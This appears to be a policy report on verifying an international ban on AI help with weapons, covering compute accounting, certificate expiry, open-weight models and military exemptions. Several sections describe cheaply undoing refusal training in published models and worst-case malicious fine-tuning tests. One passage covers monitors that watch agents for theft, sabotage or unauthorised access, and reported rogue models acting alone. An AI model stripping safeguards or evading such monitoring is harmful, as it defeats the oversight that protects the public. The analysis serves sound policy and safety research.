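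State B can collect intelligence without State A's permission. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have accepted this and forbidden members to interfere with each other's monitoring. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. AI work is harder to spot than a nuclear programme, though, because its only conspicuous physical ingredients are chips and data centres.

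Intelligence about a hidden model may convince State B but not other states. State B may lose its source if it reveals how it learned of the model, but if it reveals nothing, other states have to consider that it may be mistaken or lying. A whistleblower's report is easier to use when it contains something inspectors can check themselves, such as the address of a server room.

### What is possible now

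The main reports on verification seem to disagree about how soon this could work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but think they could with five years of serious effort. States would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to run confidential checks.

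Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. They say that most of the methods they examined need years of research, but that a government can make up for some of the missing technology by letting inspectors into its data centres. They estimate that one device for monitoring existing chips could be ready for use in less than two years.

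Much of the difference comes from what each group expects governments to tolerate. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work without exposing it. If so, inspectors cannot ask to see everything. State A might well give Scher and Thiergart's inspectors the access they need to Model H, but not to Model M.

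Baker and colleagues also conclude that whistleblower programmes and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, while a determined state could probably defeat the chip-based methods until engineers make substantial progress on them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports wide disagreement about checks built into hardware. Optimists expected them to take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought them impossible between rival states.

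The agreement among these reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people wrote much of this literature. Miles Brundage helped write the RAND and Oxford papers, and Scher helped write the Oxford and MIRI papers. Both took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief, along with Baker, Harack and Trager. They know the subject well, but nobody has yet tried a complete version of any of these schemes on a government determined to cheat.

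### State A's models

For Model H, State A could begin with methods that need no new chips. Its institute could include the model's fingerprint in the verdict, and State B's inspectors could make unannounced visits and re-run a sample of logged answers. This would make it risky for the company to give most of its customers a different model. These methods would probably miss a copy that ten people use.

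The developer of Model O has published the file, so anyone can compute its fingerprint and confirm that the institute tested the same version. This check does not cover the altered copies that people make after downloading the file.

The defence ministry might agree to declare the size of the cluster that runs Model M, even if it will not say what the cluster does. Suppose the cluster has 5,000 H100s. Over a year they could perform about 6 × 10^25 useful operations, so if the count was right, State B could rule out a training run of 10^26 operations there that year. But the same chips could complete more than 6,000 specialisation runs of 10^22 operations each, and State B could not tell from the count whether they had.

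State A should therefore claim completeness only for models above a stated size. With a registry and good accounting, it could eventually offer credible evidence that nobody on its territory had trained an undeclared model above that size. The size would have to be well above the margin of error, and State A would have to lower it as developers learned to do more with less computing power. It could not offer such evidence for smaller models. If State B suspected that a few officials had adapted Model O for weapons work, it would have to rely on its own intelligence services or on someone close to the project who was willing to talk.

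## How long a finding stays valid as models change

A matching fingerprint shows that Model H uses the same parameters the institute tested. The finding may still be out of date, because people can do more with those parameters as tools, software and science improve. A certificate for Model H therefore needs rules for when it expires.

### What makes a finding out of date

Seven kinds of change can make a finding out of date even if the company doesn't launch a new model. Further training is the only one that always alters the parameters, so the fingerprint check would usually miss the other six.

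| Change | What it might look like for Model H | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The company trains the model on more chemistry | The company |
| New tools | The model gains access to scientific databases | The company or a customer |
| Longer working memory | A user can load a whole laboratory notebook at once | Usually the company |
| Agent software | A program lets the model work through a long job and check its own results | Anyone with access |
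| Better prompting | Users learn to ask for several answers and keep the best | Anyone with access |
| Weakened safeguards | The company exempts an account from its filters | The company |
| New scientific data | A journal article explains a step that used to fail | Any scientist |

Weakened safeguards undermine only the safeguard claim, since testers check the capability claim with the protections already off. The other changes can undermine both.

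Such changes can produce large gains. In the British institute's security tests, two weeks of software work raised a model's success rate by half. The gains also differ between models, as the petunia task showed, so testers cannot apply one standard allowance to every model.

In a 2024 review of its own work, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of seriously underestimating the models' abilities to be low, but any customer can use both methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can bring out new abilities with less training than before.

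More testing can change a finding within weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for computer security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, further evidence and evaluations had convinced the company that the model had reached that level.

The standards for judging a model can also change. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July, and one revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such a change could alter the meaning of a certificate that described Model H as "below the developer's threshold". The baseline for measuring uplift can change too. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while the 2025 trial of novices used the internet as it was at the time. As search engines add better AI, tests against the current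 internet will show less uplift from Model H, even if the model is as dangerous as before. A certificate should therefore specify both the exact threshold and the baseline.

Baker and colleagues write that even if verifiers can prove a model scores below a limit, someone must still work out whether the limit addresses the danger. That analysis can go out of date while the model's score stays the same.

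### Retesting triggers now in use

Developers and regulators already have rules about when to look at a model again, though none of them was written for an international ban.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publish a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For models it uses only internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but only if the new risk concerns misaligned AI or automated research. A large improvement in an internal model's ability to do weapons work would not by itself trigger this rule.

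OpenAI's framework requires the company to measure its models' biological and chemical abilities at each deployment the framework covers. It puts nuclear and radiological abilities in a lower category without that requirement, which would leave a gap under a ban covering all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a further safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

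The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed triggers for reassessing a model. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to think their safety argument no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, serious incidents, near misses or better testing methods. If a signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers receive the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time".

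The code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. A developer can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will go on sale within a month, or if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe. The second exception would be a problem for State B, because the older model could stay on sale without an updated report.

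California's SB 53, which New York's law closely follows, requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

| Rule | Event that requires a new look | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a significantly more capable model | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Each covered deployment; each move to a new stage | Periodic deeper tests |
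| EU code | Material change to the model, its use or the evidence | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | Yearly review of the developer's framework |

The terms "significantly", "material" and "substantially" have no numerical thresholds, and the developer is always the first to judge whether they apply. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer, meant to keep a finding valid while the company scaled up its models. In 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not confidently predict such a buffer.

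### How long a margin lasts

A finding lasts longer if the model was well below the threshold when the institute tested it. Suppose the institute sets the threshold for meaningful uplift at planning stand-in jobs that take a specialist 40 hours, and Model H can manage 10-hour jobs. The margin is fourfold, so the ability must double twice to reach the threshold. In general, a margin of *m* lasts for the doubling time multiplied by log₂ *m*.

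METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) tracks the longest task a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) used a stricter version of the measure, requiring 80% success, and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months. The fourfold margin would therefore last about eight months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one.

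METR also calculated a figure of 89 days using only data since 2024. It later lowered some recent values by up to 20%, so the true figure may be somewhat longer.

| Margin | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Fourfold | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Eightfold | 9 months | 12 months | 21 months |

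Weak elicitation shortens these periods. If better prompting would have let Model H plan 15-hour jobs, the real margin was only about 2.7-fold. That margin would last less than six months at the four-month doubling rate and about ten months at the seven-month rate. The period also starts on the last day of testing, so each week officials spend drafting the certificate leaves it useful for one week less.

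General task measures are only a stand-in for weapons uplift. METR's tasks mostly involve software, where a model can see an error and try again within seconds. Laboratory work gives slower and less clear feedback. The measures also record what a model does by itself, while uplift depends on what a person does with its help. Uplift also need not rise smoothly. Models might add little for a year and then a great deal once they could help with the one step that had been stopping people.

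The doubling rates also describe a succession of new models. If the company left Model H unchanged, its ability would grow only as fast as people found better ways to use it. The calculation suits a service that the company keeps updating under the same name, and is probably too strict for a frozen one. An institute with a year or two of its own results on stand-in tasks should use the rate from those results.

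### Three ways for a certificate to end

A fixed expiry date is the easiest rule for State B to check, because State B needs to know only the date. But regular retesting takes time, and the EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. If State A had five advanced models and tested each twice a year, one team would need 200 business days at that pace, most of a working year. A finding could also become outdated before it expires, since the company could connect Model H to a powerful new tool the day after certification. Deadlines can lower the quality of testing too. In 2024, after finishing a round three days late, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation.

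**Defined events** direct testing to where something has changed. If every update counted and the company updated Model H every two weeks, the institute would need 520 business days of testing a year, or two teams working full time. The institute would therefore have to ignore small updates, but a company could then split a large update into steps too small to count. Suppose an update triggers a test only if it raises the model's measured ability by at least 10% over the previous version. Seventeen updates of 9% each, made over about eight months, would multiply the ability more than fourfold and use up the whole margin without triggering a test.

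Institutes can keep a series of small updates from escaping testing by comparing each update with the last version they tested in full. Under that rule, the second of two 9% updates would trigger a test. The EU code has a similar rule for models that developers claim are as safe as an earlier one. The earlier model must have completed a full assessment, so a developer cannot justify a chain of versions by comparing each one only with the one before. But models already on sale when the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference without a full assessment, provided the developer has no reason to think their risks unacceptable.

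The wording of an event can also cause disputes. In February 2026 safety experts accused OpenAI of omitting required protections for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for computer security. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only when High-level security ability came "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's framework uses those words to describe the risk, but its list of required safeguards contains no such condition. The argument revived after the Hugging Face break-in because the models involved had reportedly worked alone for days, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). Two rival governments would have much more reason than OpenAI's critics to dispute such a phrase.

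Continuous monitoring means automated systems watch the model all the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that examines its agents' actions for signs of theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a service that occupied 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more for monitoring.

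OpenAI's system looks for misbehaving agents, and monitoring for weapons uplift may not cost the same. Monitoring can support the safeguard claim by showing that filters are running and that staff act on alerts. It cannot establish the capability claim, because a month without alerts may only mean that nobody tried to misuse the model. State B would also have to trust monitoring records held by State A's company. MIRI thinks states might be able to monitor every copy of a model if its parameters stay secure in a few data centres, which is impossible for models with published parameters.

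A certificate works best with a fixed expiry date and a defined set of events that end it sooner. Monitoring is worthwhile mainly for a model whose compliance depends on its safeguards.

### A validity clause for Model H

If Model H had passed with a fourfold margin, the clause could read:

1. *Coverage.* This finding applies to Model H with the fingerprint, tools, working memory and agent software listed in the annex. It measures uplift against the threshold and the baseline tools recorded there.
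2. *Latest date.* The finding lapses five months after the last day of testing.
3. *Updates.* The company must give each changed version the institute's short planning test before customers receive it. The finding extends to that version only if it scores no more than 10% above the last version that the institute tested in full.
4. *Safeguards.* Any separate finding on safeguards lapses after three months. It lapses sooner if the company weakens a filter or exempts an account without informing the institute within one working day.
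5. *Outside discoveries.* State B may request a review twice a year without giving a reason. The institute must respond within 20 business days.
6. *Effect.* A lapse is not a finding of breach. State A may no longer cite the finding, and the company may not update Model H until the institute has tested it again.

A five-month validity period fits within the margin if ability doubles every four months, even if elicitation was as weak as in the 15-hour example. It would be slightly too long if elicitation was that weak and ability doubled every 89 days. State A would probably ask for a longer period, and the institute could justify one if its own tests showed slower growth.

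The third item depends on the company reporting its scores honestly, so the institute should repeat the short test on a random sample of versions. The test also has to be hard enough to leave room for higher scores. Models already beat specialists on the British institute's question sets, and a model near the top of the scale could improve greatly without its score rising 10%.

The fifth item lets State B act on secret knowledge of a route that the testers missed. But if State B makes a sudden request soon after a scientific publication, State A might infer which discovery worried it. State B could avoid this by using both requests every year, at times chosen in advance, whether or not it had anything to report.

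## Open-weight and modified models

When a certificate lapses, State A can stop its company from updating Model H. It has no such control over Model O, because the developer has published the model's weights (parameters) and people everywhere may already have copies.

### Why a safeguard claim fails

A claim about a model's safeguards depends on somebody keeping control of them. When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gains that control. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. They add that the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or trace misuse to its source. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the open-weight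 GLM models.

State A's regulators lose the ability to monitor use at the same moment. For Model H, they can demand the company's logs and check that the filters were running. Model O has no central logs because users can run private copies, often in other countries.

Users can also change the model. The company's filters do not come with the file, and people can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues note that honest users sometimes weaken that training by accident when they adapt a model to their own work. Some models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone modifies them. In November 2026 the American company Reflection compared its new Beam model with 12 other open-weight models in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Ten of the 13 refused fewer than 36% of the high-risk biology requests in one test.

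Most people who download a large model could not alter it well, but one skilled team can remove its protections and republish it for anyone to download. State B therefore has to judge Model O by what the most capable people who might alter it could achieve and share.

State A can therefore rely only on the capability claim, which is more demanding here than for Model H. The state must show that Model O cannot give meaningful uplift even after other people have retrained it, connected it to tools and supplied information that its developer left out. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should treat a lower level of capability as dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because no later safeguard will make up for a mistake.

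### Testing a model as others might change it

OpenAI's assurance about gpt-oss-120b is based on an experiment that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They simulated a skilled attacker who had OpenAI's own training methods and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. One altered copy refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They trained another to excel at biology, and it improved substantially but still scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

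State A would need evidence of this kind for Model O. The test assumed an attacker better equipped than most real ones, which makes the result more reassuring. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some of what the model could do. Their specialist training data was limited, and they did not try restoring the material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data, so a team with better data might get further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists worst-case testing before release among the most urgent research needs and acknowledges that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate how an open-weight model would behave after realistic tampering.

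A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on sensitive biology from the training data and then trained several models from scratch. These models scored poorly on questions about that material but did as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on the unfiltered data. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models whose developers had added protections after training.

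OpenAI had tried a milder approach with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous text and roughly halving several of its biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was still about as good at biology as a similar model trained without the halving. Reducing the training data on a subject therefore seems to do much less than removing it, although the two teams used such different models that the comparison is only suggestive.

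The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small. Beam has about 73 times as many parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether filtering protects a model of that size. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, and one combination of methods defeated every defence they tried. They admit that the resistance they measured was modest in absolute terms. They think the harder problem for an attacker may be finding good material to retrain on, since a fairly harmless research collection on the subject had cost over $200,000 to make. A government weapons programme would not have trouble finding such material.

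Newer results point the same way. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject while the model was learning. In a test that used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, an attacker would need over 20 times as much retraining material to restore the subject as with filtering alone. The main result comes from a model even smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier experiment in which filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from larger models than from smaller ones. That would be good news if it held for the largest models, but the experiment stopped at 1.8 billion parameters.

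Filtering training data does more to reassure State B about misuse by outsiders than about State A's own conduct. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer could teach the missing material back fairly efficiently, while outsiders would find this much harder. If State A's company published a filtered Model O, State B would learn that amateurs probably could not get much weapons help from it, but not whether State A's defence ministry had a complete version.

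### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability claim is easiest to make for a model well behind the most capable ones. In July 2026 Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models on common benchmarks, depending on the ability tested. The AI Security Institute had earlier estimated 4 to 8 months, based on other organisations' data.

The institute's own measurements cover only computer security. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in biology could be wider or narrower, because progress there depends on different training data.

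These figures suggest how long the capability claim can last for open models as a group. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology and chemistry in July 2025. If open models trail by 3 to 12 months, the best of them would have reached similar general ability between October 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI treated its model as High as a precaution, so this does not show that any open model gives meaningful uplift. But State A could no longer defend a leading open model by saying that only closed models had reached the worrying level.

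Biology scores give some support to this reading, though they come only from a written test. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored between 48% and 61% on the test, which covers laboratory knowledge about dangerous viruses and other pathogens. A score of 31% was enough to beat the typical specialist.

### Testing a rival's published model

State B can test Model O without anyone's permission. It can run the published file on its own secure computers, so State A learns nothing about the test questions. State B's specialists can take as long as they like, use their most realistic tasks and alter the model as an attacker might. The two states' secrets obstruct a joint test of Model H, but not this test.

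Most governments can afford to run Beam. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips. Renting that server at $3 per chip per hour costs $24 an hour, which a small group with bad intentions could also afford. Serious retraining costs far more, and a small country might have to share the work with others.

American and British testers already examine Chinese models in this way. CAISI and the AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They found it well behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, though ahead of GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with such attacks. The wide margin seems to conflict with the other evaluation's finding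 of a gap of a few months, but the two evaluations used different tests and compared the Chinese models with different rivals. Neither measured help with biological or chemical weapons.

Beijing could reply that CAISI is not a neutral judge and will rank Chinese models low and call their safeguards weak. This is a fair reason to check CAISI's work, and if the model is published, a Chinese institute or a third country can do so by running the same public tests on the same file. The dispute becomes much harder to settle if the American finding rests on secret tests, because outsiders have only CAISI's word for the result.

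If State B reported that it had found no weapons help in Model O, third countries would have good reason to believe it, since State B would have preferred to find a breach. A report that it had found such help would need more scrutiny, ideally from specialists in a neutral country who could repeat the demonstration.

### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a small team in State C retrains Model O on specialist biology, and a website in State D offers the result to anyone. State B's testers download the altered model and find that it gives meaningful uplift. Some state may be in breach of the ban, but it is not obvious which. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an open question.

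Negotiators could make the publisher's state responsible for everything that anyone builds from the model. This rule would be easy to apply and would give State A a strong reason to test thoroughly before release. But State A would be responsible indefinitely for the work of strangers in countries where it cannot enforce the law. A rival could also modify Model O to put State A in breach. A cautious government would probably forbid open release.

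Another rule would hold the modifier's state responsible, since only State C's government can raid the team's offices. The EU applies a similar idea to companies. As Tse and colleagues describe its rules, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that removing a model's protections takes so little computing that it falls below any threshold for a significant modification. State C may also never hear of the team, because a project that needs only a few dozen chips leaves little trace.

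The state that hosts the file has the simplest job, because its officials can find a public website and order it to remove the altered model. Other sites may have copied the model by then, however. The website's operators may not know what they are hosting, because people who upload altered versions often leave out the original developer's restrictions on use. Engineers have ways to trace an altered copy to the model it came from, but a determined person can defeat these methods.

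State C and State D will often be countries without leading developers. Schwab and colleagues found that binding duties in such countries fall mainly on platforms, purchasers and companies that use AI, and rarely on model developers. State D may therefore already have a law that applies to the website, while State C may have no law that applies to the team.

A workable treaty would hold each state responsible for what it could reasonably have prevented. State A would be in breach if a competent test before publication would have shown that others could push Model O past the threshold. State C would be in breach if its officials took part, ignored a warning or had never passed a law against such work. State D would have to remove the file by a short deadline after another state notified it. This follows the approach of Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention.

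"Competent" is hard to define, but reviewers could compare what the team in State C spent with what State A's testers spent. If State A's institute had a budget of $1 million for altering Model O and the team succeeded with $50,000, the institute should have found the problem. If the team had $20 million and secret data from a weapons programme, State A would have a good defence. Reviewers would also have to judge State A by the methods available when the company published the model, which is another reason to lodge the test plan with a third country in advance.

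### Should states limit open release?

The best argument for open release is that most countries will never build a leading model. With open weights, they can run one on their own computers, keep sensitive data in the country and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. They would otherwise depend on a few companies in the United States and China. Researchers can also study the model, and network defenders can use it without asking a foreign supplier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that restricting the release of weights addresses only part of the problem, because researchers have also weakened a closed model's protections through its developer's paid customisation service.

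Supporters of open release also question how much risk one more open model adds when similar ones are already available. OpenAI reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most biology tests. Reflection went further and based its risk rating on such a comparison. It rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam did not materially add to the threat from comparable open models.

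This argument is sound for any single release, but a ban cannot rely on it. Eight releases, each 10% more capable than the last, would more than double the capability that anyone can download, yet each could be judged a small addition. Wallace and colleagues warn about such a series and recommend also considering absolute risk.

Reflection's main experiment with people also shows how little a comparison between models can establish. Reflection gave 20 novices five hours to write a plan for a dangerous virology task, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the experiment had no group without AI and no laboratory work, so it could not have measured uplift even with many more people.

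The main argument for limits is that publication is permanent. If State A's company discovers a weakness in Model H's filters, it can fix it the same day. A mistake about Model O lasts for as long as anyone keeps the file, and testers will make some mistakes while they have no rigorous way to estimate the worst case. Even a short delay in publication has some value. The AI Security Institute warned that the shrinking gap between open-weight and frontier models leaves defenders of computer systems less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

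Companies can delay publishing a model's weights and still release them openly. Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. But one state's limits on open release achieve little if developers elsewhere publish equally capable models a few months later, so a rule would have to bind at least the United States and China.

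For models far below the threshold, the benefits of openness clearly outweigh a risk that testers can show to be small. Near the threshold, waiting delays those benefits by some months, but a mistaken release may be impossible to undo, so State A should hold the model back until it has a comfortable margin.

State A could also give Model O to State B's testers about two months before publication. Sharing Model H this way would be a serious concession, but the company plans to give Model O away anyway, so it would lose only a short commercial lead. State B might claim a danger it could not demonstrate to block a competitor's product, so its objection should count only if specialists from a third country could reproduce the result. If State B's testers found nothing, State A could publish the model with evidence that State B could hardly dismiss as staged.

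## Models used inside governments and armed forces

State A can give Model O to its rival before release and could let foreign specialists test Model H, but it can't as easily offer access to its defence ministry's Model M. Even the European rules on AI, among the most detailed anywhere, exempt military and security work.

### What the laws leave out

Article 2 of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion also covers private companies, so the Act places no obligations on a contractor who builds such a system for a ministry. Article 2 also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, which might include a government laboratory's model.

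The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. According to Recital 24, an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble, the Act covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes, as well as military systems that the police later borrow. But it does not cover a ministry's use of a civilian product that it has adapted for defence. An EU regulator could therefore examine the commercial version of Model H but have no power to ask what the armed forces had done with their copy.

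Recital 24 of the EU AI Act justifies excluding military AI partly on the grounds that public international law is the more appropriate framework. For weapons assistance, that framework consists of treaties that never mention AI models. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exclusion goes too far by covering private companies, because the EU's highest court has confined the national security exception to work that governments do entirely by themselves. A court ruling could bring contractors back under the Act, but probably not a model that a ministry built and ran alone.

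The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join the treaty need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, provided they respect international law. The treaty exempts defence without that condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The treaty's explanatory report adds that international law still applies to military AI, so the exemption does not permit anything another treaty forbids.

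The convention was not yet in force in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article. It needed five ratifications and had only the EU's. Governments have thus been slow to bind themselves even to a treaty that does not cover their armed forces. Negotiators of a weapons ban should expect defence ministries to ask for a similar exclusion.

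### Commercial models in military use

Most of what the public knows about military use of AI concerns the United States, where companies announce contracts and journalists can sue for records. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI for national security missions, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In December the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and Grok and ChatGPT followed on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*.

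Analysts using the Maven Smart System, a platform that the company Palantir operates for the Pentagon, fed satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other models to help identify targets, according to Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian summary of BBC reporting. A January 2026 memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for AI agents to support decisions from campaign planning to selecting and striking targets.

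Outsiders have trouble establishing which models governments and armed forces are using at a given time. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In February the Pentagon said it would remove Anthropic's products by the end of August. But Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu*, a Serbian report, cites people familiar with the matter who said that some systems still used Claude in late September. The Pentagon confirmed only in early October that it had stopped. That same month, Infobae's *El Pentágono acelera sus compras de IA militar* (2026), which relays an investigation by Wired, still listed Anthropic among the companies with current Pentagon agreements. Neither the official deadline nor the list of agreements would have shown an observer when the Pentagon stopped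 using Claude.

The military version of a product may also refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", based on records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the contract language as disputed. A ministry's version that refuses less would undermine a safeguard claim based on the public product, but would not affect a capability claim.

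OpenAI publishes some limits on its defence work. Its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That list does not include biological or chemical weapons, though other terms may cover them.

Far less is public about the models that China's armed forces run, so a comparison of public records would make the more open country look like the greater worry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries.

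### Biodefence and the purpose test

Governments have the laboratories, money and expert staff to build the weapons the ban covers, and the legal power to keep the work secret. The few states with experienced weapons programmes may need AI least, because they already know a great deal. A state with competent scientists but no weapons specialists could gain much more, and Anthropic's newer tests check for this kind of help.

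Defending against biological weapons requires some of the same knowledge as attacking with them. Vaccine developers have to understand how a pathogen causes disease and how it might escape a vaccine. A ministry could have good reasons to give Model M extensive knowledge of this kind. State A could not then honestly make the capability claim, and State B would have to judge what the ministry was using the knowledge for.

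The Biological Weapons Convention has also depended on judgements about purpose since 1975. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The same sample can therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

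An inspector can ask a state to explain a tank far larger than vaccine research requires. An AI model's answer has no quantity to compare with a peaceful need, and the same answer can help a vaccine team or a weapons team. Article I doesn't list research among the forbidden activities, and most of what scientists would ask Model M counts as research. Negotiators would have to decide whether the ban on AI assistance should also cover research.

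People can agree on the facts of a project and still dispute its purpose. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet-designed biological bomblet. American officials called the project defensive because it showed what an attack might involve. Critics answered that Article I's ban on weapons has no exception for defensive work. With Model M the evidence would be weaker, because officials could change their intentions without altering any files. State B could still look for indirect signs, such as whether the ministry's biologists publish their work and whether it produces vaccines. But the Soviet Union hid a large weapons programme behind civilian research, so such signs can mislead.

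Nuclear weapons are a different case, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from three laboratories that look after the American arsenal. A ban on all AI help with nuclear weapons might forbid part of that work, so those five states would probably demand an exception.

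### How other treaties treat military secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general military exemption. A state may make small amounts of the most dangerous listed chemicals to test gas masks and other protection, but it must declare the laboratory and admit inspectors. Its total stock of these chemicals for all permitted purposes cannot exceed one tonne. Because of this cap, inspectors can often settle questions by checking amounts rather than arguing about motives.

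Any member can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site anywhere on another member's territory. To protect its secrets, the host uses "managed access", which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random. If the host withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation there.

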